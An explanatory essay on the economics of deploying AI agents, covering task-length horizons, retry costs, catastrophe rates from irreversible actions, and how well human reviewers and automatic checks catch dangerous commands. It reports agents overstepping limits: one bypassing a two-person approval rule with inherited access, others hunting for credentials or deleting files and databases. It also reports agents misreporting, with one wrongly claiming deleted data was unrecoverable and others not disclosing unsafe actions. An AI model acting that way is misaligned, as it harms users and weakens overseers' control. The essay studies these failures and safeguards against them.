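
Setting k = 1 gives the half-life model. With k below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he analysed, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones.

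Repeated failure on particular tasks could produce the same pattern. If some tasks of every length are easy for an agent and others are nearly hopeless, the easy ones slow the fall in average success as tasks get longer, even if the hazard on each task is constant. A low k is therefore weak evidence that agents adjust to a task or learn from their mistakes as they work.

Difficulty for AI doesn't rise smoothly with the time a task takes a person, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. If the hazard were constant per minute of human time, the 30-minute tasks would offer 15 times as much opportunity to fail. Difficulty rose steadily outside the 2-to-30-minute range. A LessWrong comment under the heading *Bayesians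 are updating too much on AI capability speed* also notes that some models scored higher on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours.

### How long the tasks are now

The data for these models comes from METR, which defines an agent's 50% and 80% time horizons as the task lengths at which it expects the agent to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. METR measures task length by the time a human expert would take, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete.

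GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the available tasks. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

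Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It doesn't give a success rate. If the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two versions of Ord's model imply the following task lengths at higher success rates.

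| Success rate | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The bottom two rows are unreliable extrapolations. METR's curve fits its data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher, which would be about 40 minutes instead of the two in the table. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

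Even the 50% time horizons depend on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those estimates could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly affect the doubling time.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real delegated work without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

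These figures are also evidence against a constant hazard. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks implies about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. The March figures show the same pattern, with 13% instead of the predicted 5%. However, researchers may have delegated only those long tasks that suited an agent.

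People also helped agents recover from some errors. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in real work. He estimates that extrapolating METR's chart gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models.

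Impossible tasks could explain some of the low success rate, an objection that Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible or too badly described to complete, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. The company would still have a low success rate, but longer time horizons wouldn't fix it.

### Whether long tasks become too expensive

Some analysts of agent economics have used the half-life model to argue that agents will remain too expensive for long tasks. The cost of a person's work and the cost of each agent attempt both rise in proportion to the length of the task, but the number of attempts the agent needs per success rises exponentially, so the agent must eventually cost more than the person.

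Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and an agent costs $20 for each hour of work that a person would need. The agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. Leaving out the cost of checking, the expected cost per success is:

| Task length | Person | Agent, constant hazard | Agent, k = 0.6 | Agent, constant hazard, restarting from 5-hour checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
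| 5 hours | $500 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $800 | $572 | $400 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $6,400 | $1,966 | $800 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $204,800 | $8,940 | $1,600 |

The agent needs an average of 256 attempts at the 40-hour task if the hazard is constant, and about 11 if k = 0.6. Eleven attempts is still too many, but no longer absurd.

Checkpoints change the result much more. A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to if a later step fails. If someone checks the work every five hours, a failure loses five hours of work instead of the whole task. The 40-hour task becomes eight stages with an average of two attempts each, and cost rises in proportion to the task's length. Even if each check takes a person half an hour and costs $50, the total is only $2,400. The exponential cost therefore comes from discovering failures only at the end and starting over.

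Error recovery also helps. If the agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, its half-life would be ten times longer, at 50 hours. It would then need fewer than two attempts at the 40-hour task, on average, and would cost about $1,400 per success without checkpoints. Better models have a similar effect. At the current pace, three doublings would take less than a year and turn a five-hour horizon into a 40-hour one.

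However, checkpoints work only if the task divides into parts that someone can check separately. METR excludes tasks that are trivial to split, and its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore, so someone would have to correct it before restarting the agent.

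Checking can also become the larger expense. If a person needs a fifth of the original working time to check a 40-hour task, each check costs $800, as much as the agent's attempt. At a 50% success rate, each success costs $3,200 in total, and even free computing would only reduce that to $1,600. The argument is more convincing as a warning about work that only people can check, because human time doesn't get cheaper as computing does.

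### When task success decides the answer

A higher task success rate is most valuable when there is no easy way to tell whether the work is right. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. No automatic test could have triggered a retry on work like this, so a person has to judge every attempt.

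Suppose an uncaught error in such work costs $100 and the catastrophe rate is one in a million, as in the earlier example where the ordinary failure rate determined whether review was worthwhile. Raising task success from 90% to 99% would reduce the expected loss avoided through review per task from $8.80 to $1.60, so a $5 review would no longer be worth paying for.

The same can happen in a long task where each step depends on the last. An agent that moves a company's accounts to a new system might base hundreds of entries on one wrong exchange rate. Longer tasks make an error more likely and also raise c, because there is more to redo. If the company can't check the accounts along the way, the agent needs enough nines of reliability at each step to get through the whole task.

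When margins are thin, even cheap failures can determine whether an agent is worth running. If a working invoice patch is worth $23, an agent with 90% task success loses 33 cents on each patch, while an agent with 99% makes $1.79. If the patch is worth $200, the same improvement in task success adds only about 1% to its value.

Deadlines can rule out retries. Suppose an agent prepares a payroll that must go out by midnight, and missing the deadline costs $1,000. If there is time for only one attempt, a 90% success rate means an expected loss of $100. Time for a second attempt would cut this to $10 if the failures are random. A reviewer who finds the mistake at 11:55 pm can't save the payroll unless someone can correct it in five minutes, so the company needs a more reliable agent or an earlier start.

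## Irreversible actions: how a rare mistake becomes a large loss

It is hard to guess an agent's catastrophe rate directly, but easier to build it up from smaller numbers. Let n be the number of actions the agent takes in a task, s the share of those actions that are irreversible, w the share of irreversible actions that are wrong and do harm, and u the share of harmful ones that get past any automatic block. Then

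q = n × s × w × u

Strictly, u is the expected number of irreversible harmful actions per task, but at such low rates this is almost equal to the probability of at least one. u doesn't account for human review, because the break-even formula already includes what reviewers catch.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per task, 0.8% of them are irreversible, one in 10,000 of those is wrong, and nothing blocks the wrong ones. The agent takes an average of 0.8 irreversible actions per task, so its catastrophe rate is 80 per million tasks. This is about 15 times the break-even rate of 5.25 per million in the base example, so the company should keep its reviewers. The agent gets 99.99% of its irreversible actions right, but it would have to get no more than about one in 152,000 wrong to break even.

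Reducing any of the four numbers reduces q in proportion. An automatic check that missed 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did in a small test, would cut the rate to about 14 in a million, which is still too high.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions per task is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe on each task as one that takes 100, even if it is equally careful at every step. If reviewing the longer task costs ten times as much, the break-even catastrophe rate rises slightly more than tenfold, and the decision whether to review stays the same. If the review still costs $5, the agent must be much safer at each step to justify skipping it.

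### Where the 0.8% comes from

The share of irreversible actions comes from the study of agent use that Anthropic published in February 2026. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A Claude model read each call with its instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the action could be undone. It labelled about 8,000 calls irreversible. Anthropic compared the labels with internal data where possible, but privacy restrictions prevented its staff from inspecting the sampled calls.

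A single call often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether an action is reversible. A delete command may look permanent although the company has a backup, or look recoverable although the backup is on the same disk. The study also couldn't track whole sessions, so it could miss damage from a series of steps that each seem reversible. Some actions may not have been real, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample took place. The true share of irreversible actions could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

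The share of calls that are irreversible also varies between agents. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and tasks with many steps contributed more calls than short ones. A customer service agent that looks up an order, reads the refund policy and sends an email takes an irreversible action in one call out of three. A company can count its own n and s in its agent's logs.

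### Many small losses and a few huge ones

The comparison with the break-even rate used an average cost of $1 million per harmful action. Most irreversible actions could never cost that much. For example, a wrong email to a customer usually requires only an apology.

C must be the average loss across the same mistakes that are included in q. If 99 out of 100 wrong irreversible actions cost $100 and the other one costs $1 million, C is $10,099. At 80 mistakes per million tasks, the expected loss is then 81 cents a task, compared with $80 if every mistake cost $1 million. A reviewer who catches 80% of both kinds of failure would save 65 cents a task on irreversible actions and 80 cents on ordinary failures, so a $5 review would not be worth its price. If ten of the 100 mistakes cost $1 million, the reviewer would save a total of $7.21 a task, and the company should keep the review. With q unchanged,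 the review starts to be worth its price when about 6.6% of the mistakes cost $1 million.

A company that estimates C from its own records may get it badly wrong. Even if 6.6% of mistakes cause huge losses, there is a 26% chance that the first 20 mistakes will all cause small ones. Averaging those small losses would put C at $100 instead of about $66,000. The company would have to run about 250,000 tasks to see 20 mistakes.

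The analysis is clearer if expensive mistakes have their own rate. In the example, million-dollar mistakes happen in 0.8 tasks per million if they are 1% of all mistakes, which is below 5.25 per million, and in 8 tasks per million if they are 10%, which is above it. The $100 mistakes add less than a cent to the expected loss per task, so the company can ignore them.

The loss from an irreversible action also depends on when it happens. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action early in a task can limit later corrections, so the loss includes everything that follows from it. Suppose an agent moving a company's accounts to a new system deletes the old ledger, then finds that it misread a column. If the agent still had the ledger, the misreading would be an ordinary failure that it could fix by starting again. If it had waited to delete the ledger until someone had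 checked the new accounts, the deletion would have caused almost no loss.

Some of the loss may fall on people who have never used the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 reported incidents. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Customers could not recover the lost time after the service restarted. If C includes only the losses to the company running the agent, the break-even rate will be too high.

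### How agents do damage while trying to help

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. The agent may also, without any ill intent, do more than the user wanted or misunderstand what its action will affect.

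Agents often exceed a request because the request is vague. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, an agent hit a login error and searched the system for other credentials. The PocketOS agent did much the same before it deleted the database.

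*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this behaviour with a benchmark of 500 harmless requests. One request is to tidy a folder containing two project files, two pieces of junk and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for the live system. In the paper's illustration, three of the four agent products deleted the passwords.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. Across the models tested, OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, about 75% compared with 70%, although the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. This is fairly good evidence that a company can greatly reduce harmful actions without waiting for a model that is better at its tasks.

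These percentages are much too high to use as w, because every scenario contained something for an overeager agent to get wrong, and the benchmark also counts actions that destroy nothing, such as reading private files. Clearer instructions seem to help, but how much is uncertain. In a set of 76 scenarios, removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate for the model GLM-4.6 from zero to 17.1%. With more varied scenarios, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

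An agent can also stay within its instructions but misjudge what a command will affect. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies wrong details, such as the wrong email recipient or transfer account, as the most common way a reasonable plan fails in execution. In one example from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

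In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which make a folder stored in one place also appear in another. Deleting what looks like a spare copy can therefore delete the original. At that speed, a person watching the screen would have lost thousands of files before working out what was happening.

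If an agent is wrong about the state of a system, a series of otherwise sensible commands can be destructive. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then found the original folder empty and concluded that the move had succeeded, although that folder would have been empty either way. Looking for the new folder instead would have revealed the problem, and doing so before the first move would have prevented the loss.

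### Each retry is another chance to do damage

The cost of retries calculated earlier left out the risk of irreversible actions. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so if q is now the chance of an irreversible harmful action per attempt, the expected number per finished task is

q/p

The break-even formula should use this rate. Suppose an agent's catastrophe rate is 4 in a million per attempt, and automated tests catch all its ordinary errors. The reviewer then has no ordinary failures to catch, and the break-even rate is 6.25 catastrophes per million finished tasks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts causes 4.4 per million finished tasks and can work alone. One that succeeds on half its attempts causes 8 and needs a reviewer, assuming that $5 covers the review of all attempts at a task. The company could remove that reviewer once the success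 rate rose above 64%, or once the catastrophe rate per attempt fell below about 3.1 in a million.

If an agent already succeeds at most tasks, raising its success rate further only slightly reduces the number of catastrophes per finished task. Going from 90% to 99% task success reduces catastrophes per finished task by 9%, while making irreversible mistakes ten times less frequent reduces them by 90%.

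The effect is larger when an agent fails the same tasks every time. Suppose, as before, that METR's GPT-5 agent can't do a third of its tasks and succeeds on half of its first attempts. If it tries everything once, it makes two attempts per finished task, which means 8 catastrophes per million finished tasks at the rate above. If it makes up to ten attempts at each task, the figure rises to 26, because it spends most of its attempts on tasks it can't do. Giving up early therefore reduces catastrophes as well as computing time.

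An agent's next attempt after a failure may also be more dangerous than its first. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated everyday obstacles such as missing files, denied permissions and broken web links. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did something that the researchers' grading model rated as unsafe with medium or high severity. In half of these runs, the agent didn't report the unsafe behaviour to the user. Making the model think for longer didn't reduce the problem.

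In one trial run, an agent using GPT-5.2 had to open a text file on a researcher's website, but the link was broken. It tried to guess other addresses, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file was a well-known AI safety test containing requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. As a result, OpenAI blocked the account and reported it to the billing contact, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

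Many of the behaviours in this study were reversible or only risky, such as searching folders unrelated to the task, so 64.9% is far above any plausible catastrophe rate. The researchers also chose the obstacles, and some tasks were impossible. But the study supports the idea that ordinary failures lead to dangerous actions, because unsafe behaviour was associated with agents exploring after an error.

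If the catastrophe rate is q₁ on the first attempt and q₂ on every later one, the expected number of catastrophes per finished task is q₁ + q₂ × (1 − p)/p. The table sets q₁ to 4 in a million and compares agents whose rate stays the same on every attempt with agents whose rate is ten times as high after a failure, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Success rate per attempt | Catastrophes per million finished tasks, same risk on every attempt | Catastrophes per million finished tasks, ten times the risk after a failure |
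|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 44 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Raising task success from 90% to 99% nearly halves the catastrophe rate in the right-hand column, bringing it below the break-even point of 6.25 in a million. The ordinary failure rate could then determine whether the agent needs a reviewer, even though each ordinary failure causes little loss. However, Jha and colleagues studied what agents do after an error within a single run. Starting each retry in a fresh session, with no memory of the obstacle, might avoid some of the extra risk.

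### What the Replit and Knight Capital losses reveal

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a company founder. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back.

If he had believed the agent, the loss would have been permanent. If rebuilding each of the roughly 1,200 records took half an hour at $50 an hour, the cost would have been about $30,000. At that average loss, the break-even catastrophe rate in the base example would be 175 in a million, about 33 times the rate for a $1 million loss. The same deletion could cost far more at a company that needs its database to serve customers continuously, so using one value of C for all deleted databases makes little sense.

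Knight Capital's loss in 2012 was far larger and came from conventional software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old program still on that server kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order.

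Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those too. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Knight lost more than $460 million, slightly above the often-quoted $440 million. Ten months earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The larger loss was about 60 times the smaller one, although both came from software mistakes at the same firm.

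Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Srivastava and Sah make this mistake when they apply their expected-loss formula to Knight. They take the $440 million loss, assume a 90% chance that a failure leads to harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and write

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

where P(F) is the probability that deploying new software causes a failure. Solving for P(F) gives 98%, and they conclude that failure was almost certain.

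The right-hand side averages over many deployments, including those in which nothing goes wrong, while the left-hand side is the loss from one deployment that did go wrong. Equating them is like the cyclist dividing the $1,000 loss from a stolen bicycle by its $1,000 price and concluding that thieves take it every day, when the true rate in that example was one day in a thousand.

The calculation also makes the probability of failure depend on how quickly someone stops the damage. If Knight had halted trading sooner and lost $45 million, the same equation would put P(F) at 10%, although the technician would have made the same mistake. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the equation puts P(F) at 102%.

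A single loss shows how severe a failure can be, but estimating the probability of failure also requires knowing how many similar deployments went well. If Knight's chance of such a failure were one in 1,000 per deployment, Srivastava and Sah's other numbers would give an expected loss of $450,000 per deployment instead of $441 million. They assume that closer oversight would cut the chance that a failure causes harm from 90% to 15%, which would save $375,000 per deployment. They suggest this oversight would cost $1 million to $5 million a year, so it would pay for itself if Knight made at least 3 such deployments a year at the lower cost, or 14 at the higher one.

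## What human review catches, and where to place it

A reviewer can prevent an irreversible action only by seeing it before it happens. The catch rates in the break-even formula, d_f for ordinary failures and d_q for irreversible actions, therefore depend on when the review takes place.

Inspecting finished work can catch a faulty patch, but d_q is zero for anything the agent has already deleted. Inspection can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a script in the pull request that would delete records when the company runs it.

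A programmer who approves each action before it runs can refuse a delete command, but can't tell from a list of sensible commands whether the patch will work. Someone who approves the agent's plan before it starts can catch a bad approach or an unnecessary deletion, but not a mistake in carrying out the plan. For example, the Gemini agent was following a reasonable plan when it destroyed files by moving them into a folder that didn't exist.

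Since these reviews catch different failures, a company should estimate the value of each separately. In the base example, inspecting finished work saves 80 cents a task, all of it from ordinary failures, while approving actions beforehand saves d_q × q × C. For an agent with a catastrophe rate of 10 in a million, approval saves $8 a task if the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions, but only $1.36 if they catch 13.6%.

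### How many dangerous actions people stop

The 13.6% comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 to support its change of default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.)

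Only 143 testers refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

Adding a human reviewer after the check would therefore have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been as good at spotting the 116 commands the check missed as they were at spotting the rest, they would have caught about 17 instead of 6. Ignoring ordinary failures, a reviewer who catches 6 in 116 is worth $5 a task only if at least 97 tasks in a million would end in an irreversible harmful action with the check alone.

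Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

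Real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe commands, and an attentive person would approve nearly all of them too, so the approval rate doesn't measure what users miss. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more informative. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people seem to think harder about one substantial decision than about hundreds of small ones.

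Users avoid the prompts altogether in the quarter of interactive sessions that start with permission checks switched off. If dangerous commands are equally common in those sessions, a 13.6% catch rate falls to about 10% across all interactive sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

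A person who approves one step at a time may also fail to see where the steps lead. The baseline in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a conventional approval prompt that shows neither the command's arguments nor the earlier actions the command builds on.

Anthropic's experiment probably understates what a careful reviewer can do. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing at stake. A programmer responsible for live customer records has good reason to read the prompt. The result also favours a product that Anthropic sells.

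*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with a much higher catch rate. People who reviewed actions as they came up stopped 142 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's instructions, or 60%. Each person saw seven such actions, which may have made them more suspicious than someone who meets a single dangerous command in a long session. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped a smaller share, by 25 percentage points.

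### How good the automatic check is

The 89% figure should also be read with caution. In an earlier test, published in March 2026, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It could be higher still, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, which leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

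In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Later work improved the check, at least against deliberate attacks. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the check's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use either.

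Anthropic also compared real sessions that a safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions when the automatic check is on, the harmful share falls even if the check prevents nothing.

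Automated inspection of finished code can be made to catch more errors too, but it then raises more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI reviewers caught 67 of 110 defects, up from 33, when they were instructed to look for what the visible tests don't cover. The share of correct code they wrongly flagged also rose by 20.7 percentage points. In the base example, the extra catches would save 31 cents a task, but about 19% of tasks would have an extra false alarm. The instruction would save money overall only if handling a false alarm cost less than about $1.66.

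### Weak review and safe agents

The table applies the measured human catch rates to the base example, where a review costs $5. It assumes the reviewer catches the same share of both kinds of failure.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Catastrophe rate above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Base example | 80% | 5.25 in a million |
| People who each saw seven overreaching actions | 60% | 7.4 in a million |
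| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 28 in a million |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 36 in a million |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 99 in a million |

The experiments didn't measure how well people catch ordinary failures, but this hardly matters here, because the 36 in a million would rise only to 37 if the testers caught none.

Suppose each task is worth $20 and the agent's catastrophe rate is 20 in a million. Without review, ordinary failures cost an average of $1 a task and irreversible actions cost $20, so the company loses $1 on every task. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of both prevents $2.86 of losses per task but costs $5, which raises the company's loss to $3.14. A reviewer who catches 80% for the same $5 would give the company a profit of $10.80 per task.

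This company should stop paying the distracted reviewer, as the break-even formula shows, but the agent is just as dangerous as before. The company needs a more attentive reviewer or another safeguard, and should stop using the agent if it can't get either. An automatic check that blocked 89% of the irreversible actions in practice would cut their cost from $20 a task to $2.20.

### Attention costs more as agents improve

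Keeping reviewers attentive may be hard once an agent rarely makes mistakes. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The rarer the errors, the more a company has to pay people to keep looking for them. A company might then rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

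Suppose a company pays a reviewer a bonus for each task that turns out to be correct, and checking a task carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by at most ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus has to be at least $1,000, and the company would pay it on almost every task, including all those the AI got right on its own.

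*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the cost of such a scheme grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy may slow the growth, but the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proofs assume that reviewers weigh only money against effort, but real reviewers may also care about doing the job well or fear being blamed for a disaster.

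Some evidence suggests that attention fades in practice. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which some recruiters received better AI recommendations about job candidates than other recruiters did. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applications less accurately. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

A reviewer may be right to check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models someone who needs five minutes on average to find an error. A missed error takes up 600 minutes later, while one found in time takes up 10. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best policy is to check each draft for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors. If 2% do, the best policy is to spend about 4 minutes on each, which catches 58%. If fewer than 0.85% do, checking isn't worth the time.

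In each of the first two cases, 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. The better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. A catch rate measured with one agent may therefore be much too high to use in the break-even formula for its more reliable successor.

Reviewers can also trust an agent too much. Lijo asked an AI reviewer to check briefs containing figures from company filings. When he told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but people who overestimate an agent have the same reason to check less.

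Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If checking an item carefully takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer, and one item in 100 contains a planted error, a $100 bonus makes checking worthwhile however reliable the AI is. If real catastrophes occurred in 5 tasks in a million, a bonus for catching them would have to be $200,000, and most reviewers would never earn it.

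Planting dangerous commands would also let a company measure its own reviewers' catch rate, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers stopped 80 of 100 planted commands, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted commands from real ones.

### Sending only some actions to a person

Most of the 15 agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that ask for approval do so for every command or outside call. At $60 an hour, a $5 review lasts five minutes, which gives the reviewer three seconds per action if the agent takes 100 actions in a task. If an average of 0.8 of those actions are irreversible, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who checks only those has more than six minutes for each.

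An action is worth sending to a person when

probability of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of reviewing the action

Suppose one irreversible action in 10,000 is wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and reviewing an action costs $5. Review is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $62,500. The company should review deletions in the customer database but not routine emails, even though neither can be undone. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the wrong actions instead, the threshold rises to about $368,000.

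Selective review works only if something sorts the actions correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design, in which the system blocks some actions outright, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. If the sorting step labels a harmful action as safe, the reviewer never sees it. Let m be the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer. The expected loss left per task is

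(1 − m × d_q) × q × C

The table uses the earlier agent with a catastrophe rate of 80 in a million and assumes that each mistake costs $1 million and that the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they see.

| Actions sent to a person | Reviews per task | Cost of review | Loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| All | 100 | $500.00 | $16.00 | $516.00 |
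| All irreversible actions | 0.8 | $4.00 | $16.00 | $20.00 |
| Irreversible actions, with 10% mislabelled as safe | 0.72 | $3.60 | $22.40 | $26.00 |

Mislabelling one irreversible action in ten as reversible adds $6.40 to the loss and saves only 40 cents of review. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't bring the loss below $8, because a tenth of the harmful actions would never reach them. Each 1% of reversible actions sent to the reviewer by mistake adds about $5 a task, and more false alarms may make the reviewer less attentive.

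Simple rules can mislabel actions in ways that are easy to overlook. Anthropic's system lets an agent edit files in its own project without a check, because programmers can normally review and reverse such edits through version control. But an agent could overwrite a file that isn't under version control, which might hold the only copy of a password. The PocketOS agent's deletion was a single request to a hosting service, so a rule covering only file deletions would have missed it.

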